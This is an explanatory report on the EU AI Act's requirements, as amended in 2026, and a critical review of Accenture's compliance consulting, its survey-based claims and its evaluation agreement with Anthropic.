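# Accenture's EU AI Act compliance and readiness consulting

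## What the EU AI Act requires and what Accenture offers

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages until August 2028. Companies that build or use AI in the EU have to work out which of their systems the Act covers, which duties follow, and what evidence an authority could ask to see. Accenture, a consulting and technology services company with clients in more than 120 countries, is one of the consultancies that sell help with this as "readiness" work.

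### The risk classes

The Act sorts AI systems by the harm their use could do. The European Commission's *AI Act*, a public guide to the law, describes four levels. The highest level covers nine practices that the Act bans, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases. The next level covers high-risk systems, which a company may sell or use only if it meets a long list of requirements. Limited-risk systems are subject to disclosure rules. For example, people who use a chatbot must be told that they are dealing with a machine. The remaining systems are subject to almost no rules, and the Commission thinks that most AI poses limited risk or none.

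The Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Gemini, with duties that depend on what the model can do. If a bank builds a credit-scoring tool on one of these models, the bank and the model's developer therefore have different duties under the Act.

Most readiness work concerns high-risk AI systems. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act. The Commission's examples include remote biometric identification and software that sorts CVs, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan. Annex I lists EU product-safety laws, such as those on medical devices. If one of these laws requires a third-party assessment of a product, an AI system is also high-risk when it is that product or a safety component of it.

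The provider of an Annex III system can avoid the high-risk classification if it concludes that the system poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must document its reasoning before the system goes on sale, register the system in an EU database and show the assessment to an authority on request. For products, a 2026 amendment narrowed what counts as a safety component. According to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, a system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or mitigate risks to people's health and safety or to property. Software meant solely for convenience, automation or better performance has no such function, even inside a regulated product. A manufacturer that classified its systems in 2025 should probably classify them again.

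### Providers, deployers and the conformity assessment

The Act places the heaviest duties on the provider, which is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. For a high-risk system, the provider must manage risks, control data quality, write technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, ensure adequate accuracy and cybersecurity, and run a quality management system. A deployer, meaning an organisation that uses the system under its own authority in its work, has fewer duties. It must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it runs and keep the logs.

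Consultancy clients can easily misjudge whether they are providers or deployers. A company that commissions a recruitment tool from an outside firm and launches it under its own name is the provider, even if it wrote none of the code. A deployer can also become a provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or uses an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose.

Before a high-risk system reaches the market, the provider must complete a conformity assessment to check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most Annex III uses, the provider does this itself. The main exception is biometric systems, for which the provider needs a notified body (an independent organisation designated by a member state) unless it has fully applied harmonised standards. For Annex I products, the provider follows the procedure in the relevant product law, which often, but not always, involves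 a notified body. The European Union's amending regulation confirms that a manufacturer may keep using a standards-based procedure wherever the product law allows one. It also provides that the product law's procedure applies when a system falls under both annexes.

Notified bodies were slow to be designated under the AI Act, and the 2026 amendment includes a stopgap. Bodies that already assess products under the Annex I laws may, under certain conditions, also assess high-risk AI in those products for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the high-risk rules start to apply to Annex I products. A manufacturer relying on its usual notified body would do well to ask whether that body has applied for designation under the AI Act.

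Under self-assessment, a company may well launch a CV-sorting tool that no outside body has examined. Its consultant could be the only outsider to read the documentation before an authority does, so weak advice is less likely to be discovered than in a field with compulsory audits.

### Fines and supervision

Article 99 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, sets three maximum fines. A banned practice can cost up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. Breaches of most other duties, including those of providers and deployers of high-risk systems, can cost up to €15 million or 3%. Giving authorities or notified bodies incorrect or misleading information can cost up to €7.5 million or 1%. The maximum is the higher of the two amounts, except for small and medium-sized companies, for which it is the lower. A group with €10 billion in turnover could therefore be fined up to €700 million for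 a banned practice and €300 million for a failure in a high-risk system. Member states write the detailed penalty rules within these limits. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the exact current wording of the Act, with additions in green and deletions in red.

National authorities supervise most companies. The Commission's AI Office alone supervises AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same corporate group developed both the model and the system, with some exceptions for sectors that have their own supervisor. A company outside that group that only uses such a system stays under its national authority.

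### The timetable after the 2026 amendment

Under the original Act, the rules for Annex III systems would have applied from 2 August 2026 and those for Annex I products from 2 August 2027. The Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the first date by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, and the second by twelve months, to 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act*, updated by its research service on 21 October 2026, gives the current schedule.

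| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules on general-purpose models, notified bodies and governance; most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the remaining rules, with enforcement |
| 2 December 2026 | The added prohibitions; a transparency duty for certain content-generating systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026 |
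| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in Annex I products |

The added prohibitions, which the Commission counts as a single ninth practice, cover AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. They apply to makers of "nudification" apps, and also to providers of general image generators if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks adequate safeguards against it. Deployers violate the ban only if they use AI for the purpose of generating such material.

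Sources give different dates for the amendment, but the date to cite is 8 July 2026, which appears in its own text. Its footnotes date the Parliament's position to 16 June and the Council's decision to 29 June. The research service's timeline contradicts these footnotes by having both institutions adopt the regulation on 29 May. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release on the June vote, reports final approval by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions, but this was only the Parliament's part of the procedure. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm guide, gives 24 July as the publication date and 27 July as the date of entry into force.

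One reason for the delay was a lack of standards. The Act's requirements are broad (a system must be "accurate" and "robust"), and harmonised standards are supposed to turn them into criteria that engineers can test. Once the Official Journal has cited a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the matching requirement. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for a set covering high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. By October 2026, according to the European Parliament's research service, they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management systems for AI providers. The rest were still in development.

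That single standard covers how a provider runs its organisation, not how accurate a credit-scoring model must be or how much bias testing is enough. Until the other standards appear, consultants preparing clients for the high-risk rules must work from the text of the law, drafts, and international standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 (on AI management systems) that bring no presumption of compliance. Some of that work will need redoing, and a buyer can reasonably ask which parts and who will pay for it.

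The amendment also softened the AI literacy duty in Article 4, which consultancies had built courses around. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. They now have to take measures to support its development. Some duty to train staff remains, but a seller who presents one particular course as legally required is exaggerating.

### What Accenture sells

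On 14 May 2024, two months before the Act appeared in the Official Journal, Accenture announced that it was expanding its "responsible AI" services (Accenture, 2024). The company uses the term to mean designing, deploying and using AI to create value while protecting against its risks. It also announced that it had appointed Arnab Chakraborty, a senior figure in its data and AI practice, as its first chief responsible AI officer.

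Accenture mainly offers advisory and technology work. It helps clients establish policies, principles and standards for AI, then put them into practice through risk assessments, testing frameworks and continuing monitoring. In its announcement, Accenture names the EU AI Act as an example of the regulation that clients need help with. It also introduced managed services, in which it continuously monitors AI systems and controls on a client's behalf so that the client can keep up with changing rules. Accenture also offers training "academies" for clients, including their boards. It points to the programme it has run internally since 2022 as a model for these services.

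The advisory and managed services do different things for a client under the Act. Advisory work ends once the consultants have produced policies, a register of systems, risk classes and draft documentation. However, the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep collecting and analysing performance data after the sale, and deployers to monitor the systems they use. A managed service addresses this continuing work, but it costs money every year and makes the client depend on its supplier for knowledge of its own systems. That could be awkward if an authority questions the client's staff directly.

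In August 2024 Accenture and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, added a Responsible AI Platform, which is software for the same governance work. Such software is good at keeping records, repeating tests and showing who approved what. The harder questions under the Act, such as whether a scheduling tool for warehouse staff counts as "management of workers" under Annex III, require human judgement, and software can only record the answers.

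Accenture also has business ties to Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In December 2025, the two companies formed a joint business group with a practice built around Claude, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on it (Anthropic, 2025). In September 2026, Accenture also took on the evaluation of Anthropic's models. Neither arrangement is an AI Act service, but both are relevant to how a client should regard Accenture's advice.

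None of these announcements gives a buyer enough information to compare Accenture with competitors such as EY, PwC and Capgemini, which sell similar services. The May 2024 text mentions experience from more than 1,000 generative AI client projects, but it doesn't give prices or describe what clients receive. It also gives no case in which a regulator tested a client's preparation, though there could hardly have been one in 2024.

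### What a client must get elsewhere

Accenture states in its 2024 report on responsible AI that it does not provide legal, regulatory, audit or tax advice. Such disclaimers are routine in consulting, but the excluded work is a large part of what clients need for EU AI Act compliance.

Legal advice comes first, since almost everything else depends on it. Whether a company is a provider or a deployer, whether a system falls under Annex III and whether it qualifies for the exemption are legal questions. Accenture can gather the facts and propose a classification, but the client's own lawyers have to confirm it, preferably before the consultants build controls based on it. Involving lawyers early also helps because in many countries their advice is protected from disclosure in a way that a consultant's gap analysis may not be.

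Where the Act requires a notified body, the client must hire one separately. Notified bodies must be independent of the providers they assess and may not do work that could compromise their judgement, including consultancy, so the firm that helped to prepare a system could not also certify it. A provider that assesses itself takes responsibility by signing the EU declaration of conformity. A contract with an adviser cannot transfer that responsibility or any fine, although the client may be able to negotiate compensation for bad work. A client that wants independent assurance can commission an audit from a firm that did not help to prepare the system.

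### Independence: the Anthropic agreement

Accenture's independence became a public question in September 2026, in a matter outside the AI Act. The AI company Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that Accenture would place evaluators inside Anthropic. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes evaluating models, attacking them to find weaknesses ("red-teaming"), assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. The evaluators are to have access comparable to an employee's so that they can observe models during training and check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in capacity for this work over five years.

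The objection is that Anthropic pays the firm that judges it. In *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), the technology journalist Ana-Maria Stanciuc pointed out that Accenture was also already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators may see or must report. Jefferson Public Radio's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) described widespread doubts about the independence of third-party evaluators in general and about the state of their science.

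Anthropic conceded much of this in advance. It acknowledged that there were no standards or settled funding system and, as Stanciuc reports, said that the money ought to come from pooled or government sources. It was paying directly because neither existed yet. Anthropic also maintained that embedded evaluators make its accountability easier to verify without reducing it, and that it remains responsible for the safety of its models. A month later, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said it had begun giving similar access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models and will publish the results of its risk assessments. It also said that, to be independent, an evaluator should hold no equity in the company it evaluates and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

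Accenture may well pass that test on money alone, since Anthropic's fees are small beside its revenue of tens of billions of dollars a year. But the test measures dependence, and Accenture's conflict of interest lies mainly in its sales. It has a practice built around Claude and thousands of staff trained to deploy it, so a damning evaluation would hurt a product that Accenture sells. This doesn't show that its evaluators will be lenient, but it does make METR's separate, published assessments more valuable, because readers can compare Accenture's findings with them.

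The agreement is a private contract under which evaluators examine general-purpose models and one developer's conduct. This is not a conformity assessment under the AI Act, which covers a particular high-risk system and its intended use and is the responsibility of that system's provider. A company that builds a recruitment tool on Claude cannot count Accenture's work at Anthropic towards its own assessment. If Accenture is also advising the company on which model to buy, the company has reason to ask about Accenture's ties to Anthropic.

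## Listing, classifying and documenting AI systems

Accenture's published advice on preparing for the Act is short and consists mostly of questions. *The EU AI Act* (2024), a three-page brief for executives, covers five areas: governance and principles, risk assessment, testing, continuing monitoring, and wider effects such as those on the workforce, sustainability, privacy and security. Accenture closes the brief with two questions it calls the fundamentals: whether the company has an inventory of everywhere it uses AI, and who is accountable for how those systems perform.

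The work has to start with these two questions, because a company cannot assess a system it doesn't know it has. The five areas also describe the company as a whole, whereas most of the Act's duties concern individual systems, so a company could answer each of Accenture's questions well and still not know what it must do about the recruitment tool it bought last year.

### The inventory and its owners

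The Act does not require a general AI inventory, but a large company will struggle to comply without one. For each system, the inventory should record the supplier, the name the system runs under, the purpose stated in the supplier's instructions and the people its output affects. It should also record when the system first went on the market and any later design changes, because older systems may be exempt from the high-risk rules.

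Accenture writes that organisations developing or deploying AI within the EU must comply. The amended Act, which Osborne Clarke reproduces, also covers providers and deployers outside the EU when people in the EU use their systems' output. It would probably apply to a team in New York that uses AI to rank applicants for a job in Lyon.

The Act is more specific about accountability than the brief. A provider of a high-risk system needs a written framework that sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff. A deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A central AI committee would not satisfy the deployer's duty by itself, because someone close to the system has to be able to overrule or stop using the system.

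Accenture's 2024 report on responsible AI, *From compliance to confidence*, describes a multinational consumer healthcare company that had no inventory of its high-risk AI applications and no dedicated responsible AI roles. Accenture compared the client's practices with those of other companies and with current regulation, drafted principles and policies, and proposed an operating model. The project screened the client's AI applications and set up a fuller risk assessment for the riskier ones. Outside lawyers supplied a framework for following new legislation. Accenture reports that the client is now confident in its use of AI, but this is Accenture's own account, and it does not name the client or say how many high-risk applications the screening found.

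Accenture presents its internal compliance programme as another example. A steering committee that includes the chief technology officer and general counsel oversees the programme, which reports regularly to an audit committee. Accenture first took considerable time to define its higher-risk uses, then screened thousands of AI uses and completed detailed risk assessments over a year. In a separate case study, Accenture says it also set standards for purchasing AI and developed mandatory ethics and compliance training for the 30,000 employees most directly involved with the technology.

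Screening every use briefly and then examining the riskier ones closely is a sensible way to deal with thousands of entries. But Accenture doesn't report how many uses it changed or stopped, so outsiders can't tell how strict the programme is.

### Provider or deployer

The company must next determine its role for each system, since it may be the provider of one and the deployer of another. Accenture's brief distinguishes companies that develop high-risk systems from companies that deploy systems bought from vendors. This distinction works for ordinary cases but omits the ways a buyer can become a provider.

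Article 25 lists three cases in which a buyer of a high-risk AI system becomes its provider. One is when the buyer puts its own name or trademark on a system that is already on the market. The Act allows contracts to allocate the obligations differently, so a company planning to rebrand a tool should first agree with the supplier on who will do the conformity assessment and keep the documentation.

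A buyer also becomes the provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system. The Act defines this as a change that the original provider did not foresee in its conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Retraining a bought ranking tool on the buyer's own hiring records could well qualify, but changing its dashboard layout would not.

Finally, a buyer becomes the provider if it gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. This is probably the easiest way to become one by accident, because it takes no programming. For example, if a recruiter sets up a general-purpose chatbot to score CVs, the employer may become the provider of a high-risk system.

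The new provider takes on all provider duties, and the original supplier stops being the provider of that system. The supplier must still help by handing over technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and giving access for testing. The 2026 amendment spelled out this help and made refusing it punishable by fines of up to 3% of turnover. However, a supplier does not have to help if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. A company should check the contract for such a statement before it repurposes a product.

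Purchasing is therefore a good time to catch these problems, but in Accenture's 2024 survey, only 43% of companies acquiring AI models had robust purchasing measures such as regulatory checks and third-party audits.

### Classification and the narrow-task exemption

A company should check each system against the prohibitions first, because it must stop using a banned system whatever the later steps would show. For the rest, the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* offers a checklist of six questions:

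1. Is the software an AI system as the Act defines one?
2. What purpose does the provider intend it to have?
3. Is it a regulated product, or a safety component of one, under Annex I?
4. Does its use appear in Annex III?
5. If so, does an exemption apply?
6. Does a transitional rule cover it because it was on the market early?

Accenture's equivalent is a single question about the "potential risk" of a company's uses of AI. The Commission's list is more useful for this step because each question refers to a particular provision and two people working separately should usually reach the same answer.

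The exemption in Article 6(3) needs the most care. To qualify, an Annex III system must pose no significant risk of harm and meet at least one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
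- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

A tool that only converts CVs into a standard format could plausibly qualify for the exemption, but one that ranks applicants could not, because the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling, a term the Act takes from EU data protection law, means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for instance by predicting their performance at work.

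Accenture's brief uses the language of this exemption loosely. It cites email spam filters as systems that perform narrow procedural tasks and are therefore typically low-risk. Spam filters are typically low-risk, but they don't need the exemption because Annex III does not list them. A reader could wrongly infer that any tool with a narrow task is low-risk, including one that profiles job applicants.

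The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, interpret these rules and give practical examples. They came more than three months after the deadline in Article 6(5) and do not bind the courts. Law firms describe the draft's interpretation as strict. According to William Fry's *EU publishes draft guidelines on classification of high-risk AI systems*, the four conditions are exhaustive and the Commission wants companies to interpret them narrowly. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* adds that human involvement does not by itself take an Annex III system out of the high-risk class. A provider can't rely on disclaimers either. Gowling WLG's *EU AI Act Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high-risk AI systems* reports that the stated purpose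 must be consistent across all of a provider's materials, including sales brochures and manuals.

The provider decides whether the exemption applies, and a buyer who relies on that decision should ask to see the provider's written reasoning. Claiming the exemption saves the provider of a borderline tool a great deal of work. But if an authority later disagrees, the provider will have sold a high-risk system without a conformity assessment.

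### Risk assessment, testing and documentation

Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate how serious they are in normal use and under foreseeable misuse, and reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable. It must then update the analysis with data from actual use.

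Accenture suggests suitable methods for this work, including stress testing, scenario analysis and failure mode and effects analysis (which traces how each part of a system could fail and what would follow). These are more practical than anything in the Act. But Accenture's list of AI risks mixes harm to people with harm to the company, such as damage to its brand. A register that ranks risks by harm to the company could put an unfair rejection of a job applicant near the bottom, even though it belongs near the top under Article 9.

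The brief also wrongly lists fundamental rights impact assessments among the possible duties of companies that develop high-risk systems. Article 27 assigns this duty to certain deployers, mainly public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance pricing. A bank that bought its credit-scoring system and followed the brief might assume that the vendor had done the assessment. In similar cases, the bank may draw on an assessment by the vendor, but it remains responsible for having one and must notify the authority of the results.

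Accenture asks whether a company can test its systems for fairness, explainability, transparency, accuracy and safety. The Act also requires the provider to choose metrics and thresholds in advance, test before the system goes on the market, and state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. The provider must also examine its data for bias. This often requires sensitive information, because it is hard to check whether a tool disadvantages an ethnic group without knowing who belongs to it. Article 4a, introduced by the 2026 amendment, lets companies use such data to find and correct bias if other data would not suffice and they meet conditions on security, access and deletion.

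Documentation does not appear among Accenture's five areas at all, though it takes up much of the work. Annex IV sets out what the provider's technical file must contain:

- the system's purpose, design choices and architecture;
- the origin and main characteristics of the training data;
- test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible;
- human oversight and cybersecurity measures;
- the risk management system and the plan for monitoring the system after sale.

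The provider must complete the file before the system goes on the market and keep it for ten years afterwards. Smaller companies may use a simplified form. Reconstructing design choices two years later is slow, so a company should start the file during development even though the deadlines have moved.

Accenture's other client example is an unnamed Asian manufacturer that had an AI policy and an ethics checklist but needed help putting them into practice. Accenture says a new playbook halved the time field operators needed to complete the checklist. This may be a real gain, because people tend to skip slow checks, but it doesn't show that the checks found more problems. A completed ethics checklist also wouldn't amount to an Annex IV file.

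### Self-assessment or a notified body

Accenture mentions conformity assessments once in the brief without explaining who carries them out. Providers of some systems, including those for recruitment, education and credit, do the assessment themselves. They check their quality management system, technical file and development process against the Act. An outside audit would not replace this check or give the provider a presumption of compliance.

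Providers of biometric systems may choose self-assessment only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or, where these exist, the Commission's common specifications. Since the European Parliament could report only the quality management standard by October 2026, a biometric provider should plan for a notified body and the wait for one. Standards may still arrive before the rules apply in December 2027, but relying on this for a launch would be risky.

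After the assessment, the provider signs the EU declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking and, for most Annex III uses, registers the system in the EU database. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. If a system keeps learning in use, the provider can avoid repeated assessments by describing the expected changes in the original technical file. Deployers do not carry out conformity assessments, but careful ones ask for the declaration and the instructions before signing a contract.

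### Monitoring in use

Accenture gives its most detailed advice on monitoring. It recommends a dedicated office with staff from several disciplines, tools that detect anomalies, and checks for "drift", the loss of accuracy when new data stops resembling the training data. The Act does not require such an office, and a company with two high-risk systems may not need one.

The Act requires companies to act in a certain order and within a certain time. If a deployer has reason to think a high-risk system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the system and promptly inform the provider or distributor and the authority. After a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The deployer must also keep the logs under its control for at least six months. The provider must correct, withdraw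 or disable a system that does not comply. A company needs to choose in advance who will make these decisions, because a monthly governance meeting would be too slow.

Accenture's fifth area covers whether leaders across the business have considered effects on the workforce. The Act again sets more definite requirements. Employers must inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. Deployers of Annex III systems that help make decisions about people must also tell those people that they are subject to the system.

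### An invented example

Suppose a private company with €2 billion in worldwide turnover uses four AI systems. It bought a spam filter and a tool that ranks job applicants. It commissioned a customer chatbot, built on a generative model, and launched it under its own name in 2025. It also uses software that infers the emotions of call-centre staff from their voices.

| System | Role | Class | Main duties | Applies from | Maximum fine |
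|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | Deployer | Minimal risk | Only the general duty to support staff AI literacy | 2 February 2025, softened in July 2026 | No specific EU maximum |
| Customer chatbot | Provider | Limited risk | Tell users that they are dealing with AI; mark generated text in machine-readable form | 2 August 2026 for disclosure; 2 December 2026 for marking | €60 million |
| Applicant-ranking tool | Deployer | High risk | Follow the instructions, assign oversight, monitor, keep logs, inform applicants | 2 December 2027 | €60 million |
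| Emotion recognition on staff | Deployer | Prohibited | Stop using it | 2 February 2025 | €140 million |

Article 99 sets the maximum fines. The maximum for the prohibited practice is €140 million, because seven per cent of €2 billion exceeds the fixed amount of €35 million. For most other breaches it is €60 million, because three per cent exceeds the fixed €15 million. When setting the actual fine, an authority must consider the gravity and duration of the breach, the number of people affected, whether the company acted intentionally and how far it cooperated.

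The emotion recognition software is the urgent problem. The ban on using such software in the workplace has applied since February 2025 and covers systems that were already in use. The only exception is for medical or safety reasons, which do not include measuring how cheerful staff sound. If the company used the same software on its customers, the workplace ban would not apply, but the software would be a high-risk biometric system and the company would have to tell callers about it.

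The company is responsible for building the disclosure into the chatbot because it is the chatbot's provider. If it had used a vendor's chatbot under the vendor's name, the vendor would have been responsible. Both deadlines have passed, so the company should already be complying.

The company has another year for the ranking tool. The tool falls under the recruitment heading of Annex III, and because it profiles applicants, the vendor cannot claim the exemption. The company, as the deployer, is private and does not provide public services, so it does not need a fundamental rights impact assessment for the tool. But if it put its own logo on the tool or substantially modified it, it would take over the vendor's duties, including the technical file and the conformity assessment.

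Under the transitional rule, the Act applies to high-risk systems that are on the market before 2 December 2027 only if their design changes significantly on or after that date, though stricter rules apply to systems intended for public authorities. An unchanged ranking tool could therefore stay outside the high-risk rules. Relying on this would be unwise for software that the vendor updates every few months, and data protection law applies to the tool in any case.

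### Errors in the 2024 brief

The emotion recognition example also shows the risk of relying on old guidance. Accenture's *The EU AI Act* (2024) exists in two versions. The first gave the end of May 2024 as the expected date for the Act to enter into force, and gave companies using emotion recognition on employees until "sometime in late 2024". The Act entered into force in August, and the later version moved the companies' deadline to the end of January 2025, just before the ban began on 2 February. Both versions have the same title and copyright year, so a reader with only one could easily miss the change.

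This error was harmless, since it would have led a company to stop too early. Errors about facial recognition could do more harm. Both versions describe real-time facial recognition as banned outright and give facial recognition as an example of a banned system when they discuss fines. The Act's prohibitions are much narrower. It bans real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places for law enforcement, with exceptions such as searching for missing people or preventing a terrorist attack. It separately bans building facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping, and using biometric data to infer characteristics such as race or political opinions.

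Most other remote biometric identification is high-risk but permitted under the Act, subject to data protection law. Systems that only confirm that a person is who they claim to be, such as a face check at an office door, are not in that high-risk category. A company that took the brief literally might scrap a lawful entry system or pay for advice on a ban that does not apply to it.

Accenture's longer 2024 report advises readers to get their own legal advice, but neither version of the brief does. The safest remedy is for each inventory entry to cite the article behind its classification and the date someone last checked that classification against the amended text. A company can then find the entries affected by the next amendment without redoing the whole inventory.

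## Whether early compliance brings a competitive advantage

Accenture advises companies to comply well before the law requires it, mainly for commercial reasons. Ray Eitel-Porter, then its global lead for responsible AI, and his colleague Ulf Grosskopf argued in Accenture's *From AI compliance to competitive advantage* (2022) that companies whose AI is ready for regulation will attract new customers, keep existing ones and reassure investors. The paper appeared two years before the Act became law.

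### The 2022 survey and its argument

Accenture surveyed 850 senior executives in 17 geographies and 20 industries. Of these, 95% expected the EU rules, then still a proposal, to affect at least part of their business. But Accenture judged that only 6% of companies had put responsible AI into practice. Another 69% had some parts in place, and 25% had no meaningful capability. The web version of the report doesn't explain how Accenture scored the companies, so a reader can't tell how the 6% differed from the 69%.

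The answers to narrower questions are easier to interpret. Among the companies, 62% had a governance framework, 47% had a risk management framework, and 39% had begun to use tools that reduce risks. The chief data officer or an equivalent was solely responsible for AI compliance at 56% of companies, and only 4% had a team drawn from several departments.

Accenture recommends a framework with four parts:

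- **Principles and governance:** a mission and principles that top management supports, and a clear structure for decisions.
- **Risk, policy and control:** policies that reduce AI risks, regular reporting, and monitoring of current and future laws.
- **Technology and enablers:** tools that support fairness, explainability, robustness, accountability and privacy.
- **Culture and training:** leaders who treat the subject as a business priority, and training for all employees.

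Accenture argues that a company with this foundation can assess each new law quickly and respond without starting from scratch. Companies that "wait and see" have to work through a law's specific requirements and may neglect the underlying risk. Accenture says this happened with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, but gives no figures for the comparison.

The 2026 amendment to the AI Act suggests that the argument is partly right. When the EU narrowed the definition of a safety component, manufacturers with a good inventory could find the affected products faster than those without one, but both still had to do the legal analysis. The four parts also do not cover technical files or conformity assessments.

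### Evidence from the surveys

In 2022, 36% of the executives believed that regulation would create opportunities for competitive advantage. Slightly more thought it would help them scale AI (43%) or attract and retain staff (41%). In its early 2024 survey with Stanford University, Accenture asked about responsible AI instead of regulation. In that survey, 37% said it brought a competitive advantage and 23% said it helped with staff. The questions differ too much for a strict comparison, but there is no sign that belief in a competitive advantage spread as the Act came closer.

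If customers reward compliance, they should be asking their suppliers for it, but in 2022 only 12% of companies had written responsible AI requirements into their supplier agreements. Demand has probably grown since, given that 43% of companies acquiring AI models reported robust purchasing checks in 2024. Selling to customers who make such checks seems the most believable route to an advantage. A vendor of recruitment software that can provide clear instructions, test results and a declaration of conformity should find it easier to sell to a cautious bank. The bank itself gains much less, because few people choose a bank based on how it screens job applicants.

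Accenture also links responsible AI to growth. The 2022 report cites the 12% of companies classed as high performers, which had 50% more revenue growth than their peers and were 53% more likely than others to be "responsible by design". These figures come from Accenture's *The Art of AI Maturity*, which used a 2021 survey of 1,615 executives at 1,176 large companies. The "others" in the 53% comparison were only the two middle groups, which were strong in one of two broad areas of AI capability, while the high performers were strong in both.

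The 53% figure is partly circular because Accenture partly selected the high performers for responsible AI. It scored companies on a set of key capabilities, and two of the 17 it lists are responsible AI and recent improvement in responsible AI. The growth figure dates from 2019 and the survey from 2021, so companies that were already growing fast may have had more money for governance.

Other factors could explain the growth. The high performers raised AI's share of their technology budgets from 14% in 2018 to 28% in 2021. They were also more likely than the weakest group to have formal support from senior management (83% against 56%) and mandatory AI training for most employees (78% against 51%). Accenture's growth model controls for industry, company size and location, but not for these differences. It also estimates the benefit of belonging to the high-performing group as a whole, with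 no separate figure for responsible AI.

In Accenture's favour, it appears to have selected the 17 capabilities from more than 80 with a statistical model that predicted how much revenue AI influenced, so responsible AI may really be associated with commercial success. This is still a correlation, and a company could not use it to predict what it would gain from complying early.

### What executives expect to gain or lose

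The 2024 survey produced two figures useful in a sales presentation. Executives estimated that a company's AI-related revenue would rise by 18% on average once it became a "pioneer" in responsible AI, and that one major AI incident would erase 24% of their company's market value.

The 18% revenue gain is a forecast for a stage that, by Accenture's own scoring, no company had reached. It applies only to revenue from AI-enabled products and services. If a company with €2 billion in turnover earns €100 million from these, the predicted gain is €18 million in sales, before costs.

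Share prices offer a rough check on the 24%. In an event study, researchers estimate how a company's shares would have moved without a piece of news, then add up the differences between the actual and estimated returns over the surrounding days. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) applied this method to five US firms and found an average short-term loss of 21.04%. This is close to the executives' guess, but one large loss can dominate an average of five. A short-term fall may also reverse, whereas Accenture's figure describes a permanent loss.

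Research on cyberattacks suggests more caution. *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity* (2024) found that losses looked highly significant under the usual method, but after correcting the standard errors, it found less systematic harm to company value than earlier research had claimed. Data breaches and attacks on health companies were exceptions. A 24% loss is probably too high an estimate for a typical AI failure, though a serious one could cost a company that much. Neither study tested whether companies with better governance have fewer incidents, which is what a buyer of readiness work would most like to know.

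### The late-2024 value report

Accenture's *Thrive with responsible AI* (2024), written with Amazon Web Services, includes a survey of 1,009 executives at companies with more than $1 billion in revenue and a model of how soon spending on responsible AI pays off. The benefits in the survey are again mostly expectations. For example, 64% of companies expected a strong effect on the rate at which they win contracts, but Accenture doesn't report whether any of them won more.

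The report also repeats the 18% estimate from the earlier survey, so it adds no independent evidence for that figure. It presents one new figure in two conflicting ways. On one page, 25% of organisations expect better customer loyalty and satisfaction, and on another, companies expect them to rise by 25%.

Executives now put the cost of a major AI incident at 31% of enterprise value, which includes net debt as well as shares. For a company with shares worth €8 billion and net debt of €2 billion, that is €3.1 billion, or 39% of the value of the shares if the debt keeps its value. Forty-five percent of executives thought the chance of a major incident in the next year was greater than one in four. An executive who held both views would expect AI incidents to destroy about 8% of the company's value in a year, and few boards are likely to plan on that basis.

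The payback model works as follows:

1. Accenture estimates from the survey how fast companies move through its four stages of maturity. At about 18 months per stage, the journey to the top takes five years.
2. It estimates the yearly cost from companies' technology budgets and expected running costs.
3. It takes the extra revenue from executives' expectations of what full implementation would bring, and assumes that this revenue grows in a straight line.
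4. It counts value as having arrived when one year's extra revenue covers that year's costs.

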